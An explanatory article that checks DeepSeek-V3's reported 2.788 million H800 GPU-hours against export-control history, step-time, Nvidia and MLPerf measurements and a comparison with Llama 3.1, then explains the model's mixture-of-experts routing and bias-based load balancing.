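# DeepSeek-V3: training a near-frontier AI model on about 2,000 export-restricted GPUs

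## The chips, the company and the terms needed to judge the claim

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) reports that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. It also reports that the model performed about as well as the leading closed models of the day.

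The numbers drew attention because they were so small. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), notes that Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, xAI and Meta were running clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. The United States had also spent two years trying to keep the best of those chips out of China. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before answering. R1's app went to the top of the US download chart, and on 27 January Nvidia's share price fell by more than a sixth.

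### How a language model is trained

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training program feeds in a batch of text and measures how far the model's predictions were from the tokens that followed. This error is called the loss. The program then works backwards through the model to find whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss, changes each one slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch.

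DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters in total, but each token uses only 37 billion of them. These are called active parameters, and they are the ones to count when estimating computation.

Most of the work is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict varied text, 14.8 trillion tokens of it in this case. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing a passage but unreliable at answering questions. Pre-training mostly uses fairly short passages, so DeepSeek then trained the model on longer ones, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. This step, called context extension, lets the model take in a long document at once.

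Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek also used distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, in this case a model from its R1 series. Context extension and post-training together took only about 4% of the reported GPU-hours, so disputes about the total cost are nearly always about pre-training.

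### Counting the work

Chips do all this as additions and multiplications on decimal numbers, and one such operation is a FLOP. Running a token forward through the model takes about two FLOPs per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward step takes about twice as many, because the program has to trace the error both to the parameters and to the signals passing between layers. Two plus four gives the usual rule of thumb:

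training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For a small model with 1 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Nearly all AI training runs on a type of chip called a GPU (graphics processing unit). A GPU with a rated peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that delivers 40% of that in practice would finish the job in 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so the job takes about 83 GPU-hours, and in principle 83 GPUs could finish it in about an hour.

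The rule can be checked against figures from Zhao and colleagues, who give the training computation per token for four models. For DeepSeek-V3 the rule predicts 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion FLOPs per token, and their figure is about 250 billion. The rule leaves out most of the arithmetic of attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, and this omission is roughly the size of the gap. For Meta's Llama 405B the rule comes within 1%. For DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, it is almost a fifth too low, and for Alibaba's Qwen 72B about a tenth too high. These errors are too small to matter much to the question of whether DeepSeek understated its training run by a factor of five.

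The 40% in the example is the utilisation. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, an earlier DeepSeek paper (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), defines it as the ratio of observed throughput to the theoretical maximum. Large runs fall well short of 100% because GPUs sit idle while waiting for data from memory or other GPUs, and because hardware breaks. DeepSeek calculates utilisation against the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers (the BF16 format), although V3 did much of its arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format that the same chip handles faster.

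GPU-hours and FLOPs therefore measure different things. A GPU-hour is a measure of time, so a badly run cluster uses GPU-hours as fast as a well-run one of the same size. Utilisation connects the two, so a natural way to test a claim like DeepSeek's is to divide the training compute by the GPU-hours and check whether the chip could plausibly have sustained the implied speed.

### Links between chips

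A cluster is a set of servers wired together to work on one job. DeepSeek's servers hold eight GPUs each, so 2,048 GPUs make 256 servers. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, while data travels between servers over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers.

These links matter because a model like V3 cannot fit on one chip. Its parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and training has to keep other data in memory too, but an H800 has only 80 gigabytes. The engineers have to split the model across many GPUs, which pass intermediate results to one another at every step. If the links are slow, the GPUs spend time waiting for data when they could be computing.

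### The H800 and the export rules

That dependence on links shaped the first US controls. In October 2022 the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls issued a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), under which exporters needed a licence to send certain advanced chips to China. Officials were to presume that most applications should fail. The entry for advanced chips took effect on 21 October 2022, and a chip fell under it only if it met both of these conditions:

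- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding up both directions and all of its links.
- It scored 4,800 or more on a measure of processing speed: trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip doing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers sits exactly at this threshold.

Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and the newer H100, met both criteria. The H100 is rated at close to 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score near 16,000, more than three times the threshold. Getting below the threshold would have required a severe cut in computing speed, so Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between chips instead. Fortune (2023) described the resulting chips, the A800 and the H800, as tailor-made for the Chinese market, with data transfer rates below 600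 GB/s.

Zhao and colleagues report that the H800 has 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, down from 900 on the H100. The only other reduction they list is in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs but AI training hardly uses. The arithmetic that AI training depends on stayed nearly the same as the H100's. The rule added up all of a chip's links, so the H800's connection to its host server, at about 128 GB/s, also counted, bringing the total to roughly 530 GB/s, still under the limit.

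The H800's 400 GB/s link to other GPUs in the same server carries 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 is achievable in practice. To compensate for this limited bandwidth, DeepSeek gave every server eight InfiniBand cards, one per GPU, each nominally capable of 50 GB/s and about 40 in use. Traffic inside a server therefore moves about four times as fast as traffic between servers. On an H100 with the same cards, the ratio would be nine to one.

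It was legal to sell the H800 in China until October 2023, though sales to certain end users or for certain purposes, including supercomputers, could still need a licence. The 2022 rule did not cover chips with a transfer rate under 600 GB/s, however fast they could compute. In its securities filing for the quarter to April 2023, Nvidia (2023) told investors that it had sold the A800 and H800 in China as alternatives "not subject to the license requirements", but warned that Washington might change the rules at any time to cover the H800. Nvidia also said publicly that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the chip, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

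The United States tightened its chip export rules on 17 October 2023. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was dropping link bandwidth as a test, so the old processing threshold would be enough on its own to restrict a chip. It also added a threshold for performance density, meaning processing power relative to chip area, to prevent new workarounds. Slower links no longer exempted a chip with a processing score near 16,000, and on the same day Nvidia (2023) listed the H800 in a filing among the products that now needed a licence.

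The cut-off came sooner than the published dates suggest. The formal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), gave 17 November as the effective date, and Nvidia was reportedly pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then. But Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the government had told it the restrictions applied immediately, to the H800 included. The lawful window for the H800 thus ran from its launch in early 2023 to late October of that year. (Washington has changed the limits again since.)

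These documents establish the chip's export status but not when DeepSeek bought its own chips. A purchase inside the window would generally not have needed a licence, and the 2023 rule restricted new exports and transfers but did not require anyone to stop using chips already in China. The controls seem to have limited the size of the cluster. According to Zhao and colleagues, the network design could in theory have connected 16,384 GPUs, but DeepSeek stopped at just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

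### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015, which owned and funded the new company. The group already had Fire-Flyer 2, which An and colleagues describe as a cluster dating from 2021 that grew to 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers. The engineers chose the cheaper version of the A100, which plugs into a standard server slot, over Nvidia's complete DGX server, in which fast links join all eight GPUs. They also fitted one network card per server where the DGX has nine. By their own measurements, each GPU reached about 83% of the DGX's speed on matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training, while a server cost 60% as much. They estimated that the whole cluster, including the network, cost about half as much as a DGX equivalent. To make up for the slow links, they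 wrote their own software, including a library that combines the GPUs' results on the server's ordinary processors while the GPUs carry on computing. The October 2022 rule then stopped further A100 sales without a licence. When the H800 arrived with less than half the NVLink bandwidth of an H100, these engineers had already spent years working around slow connections, which they had started doing to save money before any export rule required it.

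### The frontier in December 2024

V3 was near-frontier in the sense that DeepSeek reported test results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models available to the public when V3 was released. But OpenAI had already begun to move the frontier in September 2024 with o1-preview, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek reported beating o1-preview only on specific tests, such as the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems.

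Reaching a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4o's, gets cheaper every year as methods and chips improve. Staying level with the best models is a different problem, because they keep getting better. A cheap training run in late 2024 is good evidence about what it takes to reach a fixed level, but much weaker evidence about what it takes to keep up. By December 2026 the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. These models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3.

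## The reported GPU-hours and whether they add up

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report divides the 2.788 million GPU-hours into three stages. Dividing each stage's GPU-hours by the cluster's 2,048 GPUs gives the hours that stage would have taken with all of them running.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Time on 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 54.2 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | 2.4 days |
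| Post-training | 5,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 days |

DeepSeek also reported that each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours. The run covered 14.8 trillion tokens, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly the reported pre-training total of 2,664,000. A total taken from the cluster's job records would be unlikely to match so exactly, so DeepSeek probably calculated it from the rounded rate. If DeepSeek rounded the rate to the nearest ten thousand, the true total could be anywhere between about 2.59 and 2.74 million GPU-hours.

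Multiplying a rate by a token count also assumes that no work was repeated. In large training runs, the loss sometimes jumps and doesn't recover. Engineers then have to return to a saved copy of the model and redo the work since, which uses GPU-hours without adding to the token count. DeepSeek reported no irrecoverable jumps and no rollbacks in the entire run. If that is true, it removes one of the main reasons the real hours might exceed the calculated ones. Hardware failure is another, and Zhao and colleagues mention crashed servers, failed GPUs and memory errors as causes of restarts in long runs.

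### Checking the hours against the time per step

Zhao and colleagues also published timings for V3 training on 2,048 GPUs. The timings came from a test in which engineers rewired the cluster's network to compare V3's training speed on two layouts. The difference was within measurement error. On the layout DeepSeek was proposing, a training step (one batch of text and one update of the parameters) took 19.926 seconds.

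DeepSeek increased the batch size during the run. According to MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, it peaked at 15,360 sequences. With 4,096 tokens in each sequence, the daily output follows:

- 15,360 × 4,096 = 62.9 million tokens per step
- 62.9 million ÷ 19.926 seconds = 3.157 million tokens per second
- 3.157 million × 86,400 seconds = 272.8 billion tokens per day

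The paper's own figure is 272.80 billion tokens per day. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54.25 days, and each trillion takes 180,200 GPU-hours, which matches the technical report's rounded figure of 180,000.

This agreement is almost too close, because the reported total equals full speed multiplied by the number of tokens. A real run should be a little slower than its best steps, since the early batches are smaller and the cluster has to stop when something breaks. Most likely, 2,664,000 GPU-hours is what pre-training would take at a steady pace, and the cluster was occupied for somewhat longer. The difference was probably small, since DeepSeek said that pre-training finished in under two months, which allows for about a week of lost time.

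The paper also breaks down the 19.926-second step. GPUs were idle for about 2.06 seconds because work had not yet reached them or had already moved on, which is normal when successive layers are assigned to different GPUs. The other parts are forward and backward computation and a short parameter update. With the idle time, they add up to 19.9 seconds.

### From tokens to operations

At Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion FLOPs per token, pre-training took 250 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹², or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The rule of thumb from the previous section (six times active parameters times tokens) gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. Dividing the larger figure by 2.664 million GPU-hours, at 3,600 seconds each, gives the average speed of one GPU:

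3.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 386 × 10¹² FLOP/s

That is 386 TFLOP/s, where one TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. In the network test, the engineers measured 385 TFLOP/s and a utilisation of 38.9%. *Mathematical Foundations*, a teaching text on machine-learning systems, uses 989 TFLOP/s as the H100's peak on 16-bit numbers, and the H800 has nearly the same computing speed. The utilisation figure is also consistent, since 385 is 38.9% of 989.

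Utilisation depends on what counts as useful work. Attention relates each token only to the tokens before it, so half of the possible token pairs go unused. Zhao and colleagues left out the unused half to get 38.9%. Including it, as some other software does, they got 432 TFLOP/s and 43.7% for the same training step. The rule of thumb, which leaves out most of attention, gives 343 TFLOP/s and just under 35%. A comparison of utilisation between two companies can therefore be off by a quarter just because they count differently.

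The context-extension row seems large for such a short stage. DeepSeek described 1,000 steps on passages of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on passages of 128,000, or about 126 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the pre-training text, but it took 4.5% as many GPU-hours. The difference comes from attention, which needs more computation per token as passages get longer. At 4,096 tokens, attention accounts for most of the 28 billion FLOPs per token that the rule of thumb leaves out. Scaling those 28 billion by length gives roughly 220 billion at 32,000 tokens and 900 billion at 128,000. The whole stage then takes about 10²³ FLOPs, or 230 TFLOP/s per GPU over 119,000 GPU-hours. This estimate is rough, but it suggests the reported GPU-hours are in a believable range.

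All the inputs so far come from DeepSeek, which published both the technical report and the hardware paper. The agreement between the two shows that the company's account is consistent but not that it is true, because a company that wanted to understate its GPU-hours could choose a false training speed and derive every other figure from it.

At 100% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs would take 1.04 million GPU-hours, so a claim much below a million would have been very hard to believe. DeepSeek's figure is more than two and a half times that minimum. If pre-training really took five times the reported hours, or about 13 million, then either the GPUs ran at under 8% utilisation, DeepSeek trained on far more than 14.8 trillion tokens, or each token needed far more computation than the company said. Outsiders can test the first and last of these explanations fairly well.

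### Outside measurements of training speed

The computation per token is the easiest figure to test, because DeepSeek released the model. Anyone can download V3, count its parameters and see how many each token uses. Nvidia has also published training speeds for V3 in both tokens per second and FLOPs per second. Dividing the second by the first gives about 260 billion FLOPs per token, 4% above DeepSeek's count.

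The closest comparison for GPU speed comes from Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's open-source training software. Nvidia's engineers ran V3 training on 1,024 H100s, using FP8 and sequences of 4,096 tokens, as DeepSeek did. Each GPU processed 1,412 tokens per second, at 368 TFLOP/s. DeepSeek's step time works out to 1,542 tokens per second per GPU, so Nvidia's run was about 8% slower. At Nvidia's speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.91 million GPU-hours.

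DeepSeek went faster on a chip with slower links than Nvidia did on the full H100, but this is probably not suspicious. DeepSeek wrote its software for one model on one cluster, whereas Nvidia's has to handle many models, and the Nvidia engineers said their settings might not be the best. They also used batches of 8,192 sequences, and with smaller batches, the idle time at the start and end of each step takes up a larger share of it. Nvidia did benefit from forcing the model to send equal numbers of tokens to every expert. In real training, some experts get more tokens than others, and the other GPUs have to wait for the ones holding the popular experts.

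Nvidia's run isn't fully independent of DeepSeek, because on the H100 it used DeepEP, a library that DeepSeek wrote and released for moving tokens between experts. According to the Nvidia report, exchanging tokens between servers with standard software would have taken nearly half of each step. So the H100 result shows that a cluster of this kind can train V3 at about the speed DeepSeek reported if it has communication software as good as DeepSeek's.

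Without such software, utilisation below 8% is quite possible. In a post about a speed record on its newer GB300 chips, Nvidia reported that six months of software work had made V3 training in JAX, a widely used programming framework, nearly ten times faster on the same hardware. The final speed was 1,025 TFLOP/s per GPU, so the original speed must have been little more than 100, on a chip much faster than an H800. A team that trained a model like V3 with untuned software could easily have used several times DeepSeek's hours. This is unlikely for DeepSeek, because it had the tuned software and published parts of it, and other people have since run the code.

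The table compares the measurements. The GB300 speed is from an Nvidia post on the MLPerf results of June 2026, and the GB200 speed is from the *Performance* page for Nvidia's Megatron Bridge software. The last column shows how many GPU-hours training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take at each speed.

| Chip | Source | GPUs in the test | Tokens per second per GPU | GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens |
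|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Zhao and colleagues | 2,048 | 1,542 | 2.67 million |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1,024 | 1,412 | 2.91 million |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 256 | 4,912 | 0.84 million |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 256 | 6,338 | 0.65 million |

Only the H100 row tests DeepSeek's claim. The other two show that it now takes less GPU time to train an equally capable model. If the speed held up on a larger cluster, 2,048 GB300s could repeat V3's pre-training in about 13 days. It seems to hold up well, since Nvidia measured a loss of only 1.5% per GPU when going from 256 GPUs to 1,024. Some of the improvement came from software alone, which raised the speed Nvidia got from the same GB300 chips from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s in three months.

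### Whether the model fits on the cluster

Another way to test the claim is to model the training run on paper. The software engineer Edward Yang does this in *DeepSeek-V3: from roofline to reality* (2026), a series of posts that starts from the hardware's maximum possible performance, called the "roofline", and then corrects for real conditions. The figure of 1.04 million GPU-hours above is a crude roofline estimate, and Yang also accounts for memory and communication.

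In the post on memory, Yang's *Memory* asks whether V3 could fit on 2,048 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The parameters themselves are a small part of the problem. In Yang's accounting, each one needs:

- 2 bytes for the copy used in computation
- 4 bytes for its gradient, the number that records which way to change it and by how much
- 8 bytes for the optimiser, the procedure that makes the changes, which keeps a more exact copy of the parameter and two running averages

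At 14 bytes each, 671 billion parameters need about 9.4 terabytes, as much as 117 of these GPUs can hold. The program also has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass. In a naive setup, these alone would exceed a single GPU's memory.

Yang then applies the methods DeepSeek described, one after another. Spreading the experts over 64 GPUs and the layers over a pipeline of eight stages makes the parameters and their associated data fit comfortably. The intermediate results still don't fit until Yang discards those that take little computation to reproduce and stores much of the rest in FP8. This leaves about 18 gigabytes free on each GPU, though real software would need some of that for temporary data.

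Yang's model simplifies the run by using a later version of DeepSeek's pipeline schedule and leaving out a small module that V3 trained to predict an additional token. Neither change seems likely to alter the answer. The result addresses the doubt that 2,048 GPUs of this size might be too few to hold the run, but it isn't evidence of how long the run took.

### What the MLPerf times measure

MLPerf Training is a set of standard tests in which companies compete to train a given model as quickly as possible. The score is the time needed to reach a set quality target, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page. Version 6.0, with results published in June 2026, added DeepSeek-V3. In a statement in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion*, the cloud company CoreWeave reports reaching the target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192.

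The benchmark run took 5.54 minutes, compared with DeepSeek's 54 days on the same number of GPUs, because it starts with a model that DeepSeek had already trained. MLCommons took the released parameters and trained them for another 50 steps, because the benchmark divides text into tokens differently from DeepSeek and the change had upset the balance between experts. Competitors train that adjusted copy on C4, a public collection of web text, until its loss on text held back for testing falls to 3.6. MLCommons describes this as only a small part of a full training run.

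At Nvidia's best published speed, 2,048 GB300s would process about 4.3 billion tokens in 5.54 minutes. That is 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3, or fewer than 70 batches of the size DeepSeek used. DeepSeek's cluster, at its reported speed, would have needed about 23 minutes to process the same amount of text. Nearly all of the model's knowledge was already in the starting copy, which took 54 days to produce.

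Four times as many GPUs made the job only 2.7 times faster, so the largest cluster used 46% more GPU-hours than the smallest (276 against 189), although CoreWeave described the scaling as near-linear. Part of the increase may be due to the shortness of the test, since any fixed delay takes up a large share of two minutes. But the GPU-hours needed to train a model also depend on how it is trained, and a company that uses more GPUs to finish sooner uses them less efficiently.

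The benchmark is fairly weak evidence about DeepSeek. Several companies have now trained this design on large clusters, and MLCommons set a minimum batch of 15,360 sequences to keep the test close to the original run, so the design clearly works at scale outside DeepSeek. But the companies used much newer chips and started from DeepSeek's finished model, so their times don't show how many GPU-hours it took to make that model.

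### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

Much of the disbelief about V3 came from comparing it with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train it, more than eleven times DeepSeek's figure. Llama was trained on a similar amount of text, 15.6 trillion tokens, and the H100 is nearly equal in computing speed to DeepSeek's H800. If both companies' figures are accurate, either V3 required fewer operations or DeepSeek's GPUs carried them out faster, or both.

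The table applies the same rule of thumb to both models. It uses DeepSeek's pre-training hours.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| Speed per GPU | 343 TFLOP/s | 341 TFLOP/s | 1.0 |

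DeepSeek's and Meta's GPUs did arithmetic at speeds within 1% of each other. V3 needed about an eleventh as much arithmetic per token as Llama because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, while Llama uses all of them.

Zhao and colleagues' more exact count puts Llama at 2,448 billion FLOPs per token, 9.8 times V3's 250 billion. On those figures, DeepSeek's GPUs averaged 386 TFLOP/s and Meta's 344, so DeepSeek's were 12% faster. Part of that difference may arise because Meta's hours include interruptions that DeepSeek's calculated total leaves out. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic in FP8, which is faster, but lost time moving tokens between experts. On either count, the difference in operations per token accounts for nearly all of the gap in GPU-hours.

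The comparison with Meta is probably the best single argument that the reported hours are about right. Meta published its figure months before V3 came out and had no reason to make a Chinese competitor's claim look plausible. If Meta's hours are right and DeepSeek's are several times too low, then DeepSeek's GPUs must have run several times slower than Meta's. That would be hard to explain, because Nvidia has since run V3 on H100s at a speed similar to Meta's. The model's design can't explain the difference either, because its parameters are public.

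### What the checks cannot reach

The number of training tokens is harder to confirm than the speed or the computation per token, because it can't be reliably determined from the finished model and DeepSeek did not publish its training data. If DeepSeek trained on 20 trillion tokens and reported 14.8 trillion, the real GPU-hours would be about a third higher than reported, and the reported figures would still agree in every calculation in this section. A very large understatement is less plausible. For the real hours to be five times the reported figure, DeepSeek would have had to train on 74 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

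The checks also don't cover work outside the reported run. Before committing a cluster for two months, engineers normally train many smaller models to compare designs and settings, and they may start a full-size run and abandon it. In the network test, for example, the engineers trained V3 on two layouts of the same cluster, and the table's three rows probably exclude the GPU time spent on whichever layout they didn't use for the real run. DeepSeek said that its total excluded earlier research and experiments, which matters a great deal for the cost.

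If DeepSeek had trained V3 in full, disliked the result and started again, it would have used about twice the GPU-hours, but the released model, the time per step and the table of hours could all have been the same. Checking whether this happened would take records that outsiders don't have, such as the cluster's job logs or the building's monthly electricity use.

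## Mixture-of-experts: using 37 of 671 billion parameters for each token

V3 needed few GPU-hours mainly because its mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic per token. The model chooses experts separately for each token at each mixture-of-experts layer.

### One token's path through a layer

V3 has 61 layers. A token enters each one as a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers, which the layer adjusts in two stages. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token on its own. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. In 58 of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced that network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One shared expert processes every token, and each token also goes to eight of the 256 routed experts.

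A small component called the router picks the eight. It holds a learned vector for each routed expert and uses it to score how well expert i suits the token:

sᵢ = sigmoid(u · vᵢ)

Here u is the token's vector and vᵢ is the router's vector for expert i. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, which gives a high value when the vectors point in similar directions. The sigmoid function turns that value into a score between 0 and 1, which DeepSeek calls the affinity. The token goes to the eight experts with the highest scores, and the scores also set their weights:

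gᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (sum of the eight highest scores)

If the router picked only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4. The other experts get a weight of zero, and the GPUs skip their computation entirely, which is where the saving comes from. The layer then adds everything up:

output = u + E₀(u) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(u)

E₀(u) is the shared expert's output, and Σ gᵢEᵢ(u) is the sum of the eight routed experts' outputs, each multiplied by its weight gᵢ. Because u itself is added to these outputs, the experts only have to learn a correction to it.

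The shared expert is meant to hold knowledge that nearly every token needs, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it separately. It seems to help a little. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Ant Group, varied the proportion of active experts that were shared from none to 83%. The loss was usually lowest with a small proportion, and the study recommends a single shared expert for large training runs.

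### Where the parameters are

Each expert consists of three matrices (grids of parameters) that connect the token's 7,168 numbers to an inner layer of 2,048. That makes 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or about 44 million parameters per expert. The totals for the 58 layers follow:

- Stored: 44.04 million × 257 × 58 = 656 billion
- Used for one token: 44.04 million × 9 × 58 = 23 billion

The other 13.6 billion active parameters lie outside these experts, mostly in attention.

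| Part of the model | Parameters stored (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 58 layers | 656.5 | 23.0 |
| Attention in 61 layers | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward networks in the first three layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Output stage, which gives each possible next token a score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Input table, which turns each token into a vector | 0.9 | not counted |
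| Routers and other small parts | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 |

These figures agree with Yang's count in *An infra-oriented diagram of the DeepSeek-V3 architecture*, which is 671,026,419,200 parameters, 36,625,618,432 of them active. Yang checked the total against the index of the model files that DeepSeek published. The active count leaves out the input table because the program looks up only one row of it for each token.

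Attention holds less than 2% of the stored parameters but almost a third of the active ones, so adding experts would make V3 much larger without much changing the computation per token. In the first three layers, the ordinary network has an inner layer of 18,432 numbers. This matches the combined size of the nine experts a token uses in each later layer, at 2,048 numbers each, so a token takes about the same work in every layer.

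### Keeping the experts evenly loaded

Without some correction, a few experts tend to receive most of the tokens. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training is trained more, so its output improves and the router learns to score it higher, which sends it still more tokens. The other experts take up memory but learn little. The imbalance also wastes GPU time, because the other GPUs have to wait for those with the busiest experts.

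The usual remedy is to add to the loss a penalty that grows as the load becomes more uneven. Training then works to reduce both prediction error and imbalance, but these goals sometimes conflict. The penalty pushes the router away from a popular expert even when that expert would handle the token best. A weak penalty leaves the load uneven, while a strong one makes the model worse at predicting text.

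DeepSeek gave each routed expert a bias, bᵢ, and had the router pick the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of experts that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of those that received fewer, by a fixed amount. In V3 this amount was 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek then froze the biases for the last 500 billion. The weights gᵢ still use the original scores, sᵢ, so the bias affects which experts process a token but not how much each expert's output counts.

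Suppose a layer has three experts, A, B and C, and sends each token to two of them. Each batch has three tokens, so an even load would be two tokens per expert. All biases start at zero and change by 0.1 per step, much more than in V3, to make the effect visible. Both steps use the same three tokens.

| Token | Scores for A, B, C | Step 1 | Scores plus bias in step 2 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
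| 1 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 | A and B | 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 | A and B |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | A and B | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | B and C |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.50 | A and C | 0.80, 0.40, 0.60 | A and C |

In step 1, A gets three tokens, B two and C one. The program lowers A's bias to −0.1, raises C's to 0.1 and leaves B's unchanged. In step 2, every expert gets two tokens. Only token 2 has switched, from A to C. Its three scores were nearly equal, so switching it does less harm than switching another token would. Its weights come from the original scores, 0.50 for B and 0.45 for C, so B still counts for slightly more than C, although C now ranks higher in the selection.

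The technical report tests this method on two smaller models by training each one twice on the same data, once with penalties and once with biases. The smaller had 15.7 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the larger had 228.7 billion and trained on 578 billion. The table gives some of the scores, as percentages.

| Test | Small model: penalty → bias | Large model: penalty → bias |
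|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 51.0 → 51.8 | 68.3 → 67.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.1 → 29.6 | 70.7 → 74.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.9 → 11.1 | 37.2 → 39.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 → 22.6 | 40.2 → 46.3 |

The bias method did better on most tests. Some of the differences could be chance, because DeepSeek reports only one result for each version. The large model's six-point gain on HumanEval comes from solving ten more of the test's 164 problems. Its gain of nearly four points on GSM8K is less likely to be chance, because that test has over 1,300 problems.

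A further experiment in the technical report suggests that the bias method does better because it lets individual passages use experts unevenly, not because it avoids penalties. The penalties in the comparison above encouraged an even load within each sequence. The bias method evens out the load only over a whole batch, so a passage of computer code can send most of its tokens to the same few experts as long as other passages use different ones. When DeepSeek applied a penalty over the whole batch, a model with about 1 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.253, the same as with biases, compared with 2.258 with the sequence-level penalty. A model with about 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. V3 itself kept a very weak sequence-level penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a sequence.

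Researchers were still using the method in 2026, with changes. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study from Amazon, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) used the same sigmoid scores and biases, along with a single shared expert. But they needed several additions to keep training stable across their experiments, including a different rule for updating the biases and some controlled randomness in the choice of experts.

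### Multi-token prediction

DeepSeek also trained V3 with a small extra module that predicts one token further ahead. At each position, the main model predicts the next token, and the module combines the main model's internal result with the actual next token to predict the one after that. Training added the module's error to the main loss, multiplied by 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and by 0.1 after that. The extra prediction provides more to learn from in each passage of text, and the main model may learn to prepare for tokens further ahead.

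The module is one more mixture-of-experts layer, plus a matrix that combines its two inputs. Yang counts 11.6 billion parameters of its own, in addition to the 671 billion. It uses only about 1.6 billion parameters for each token, including the output stage it shares with the main model, so it adds roughly 4% to the training computation.

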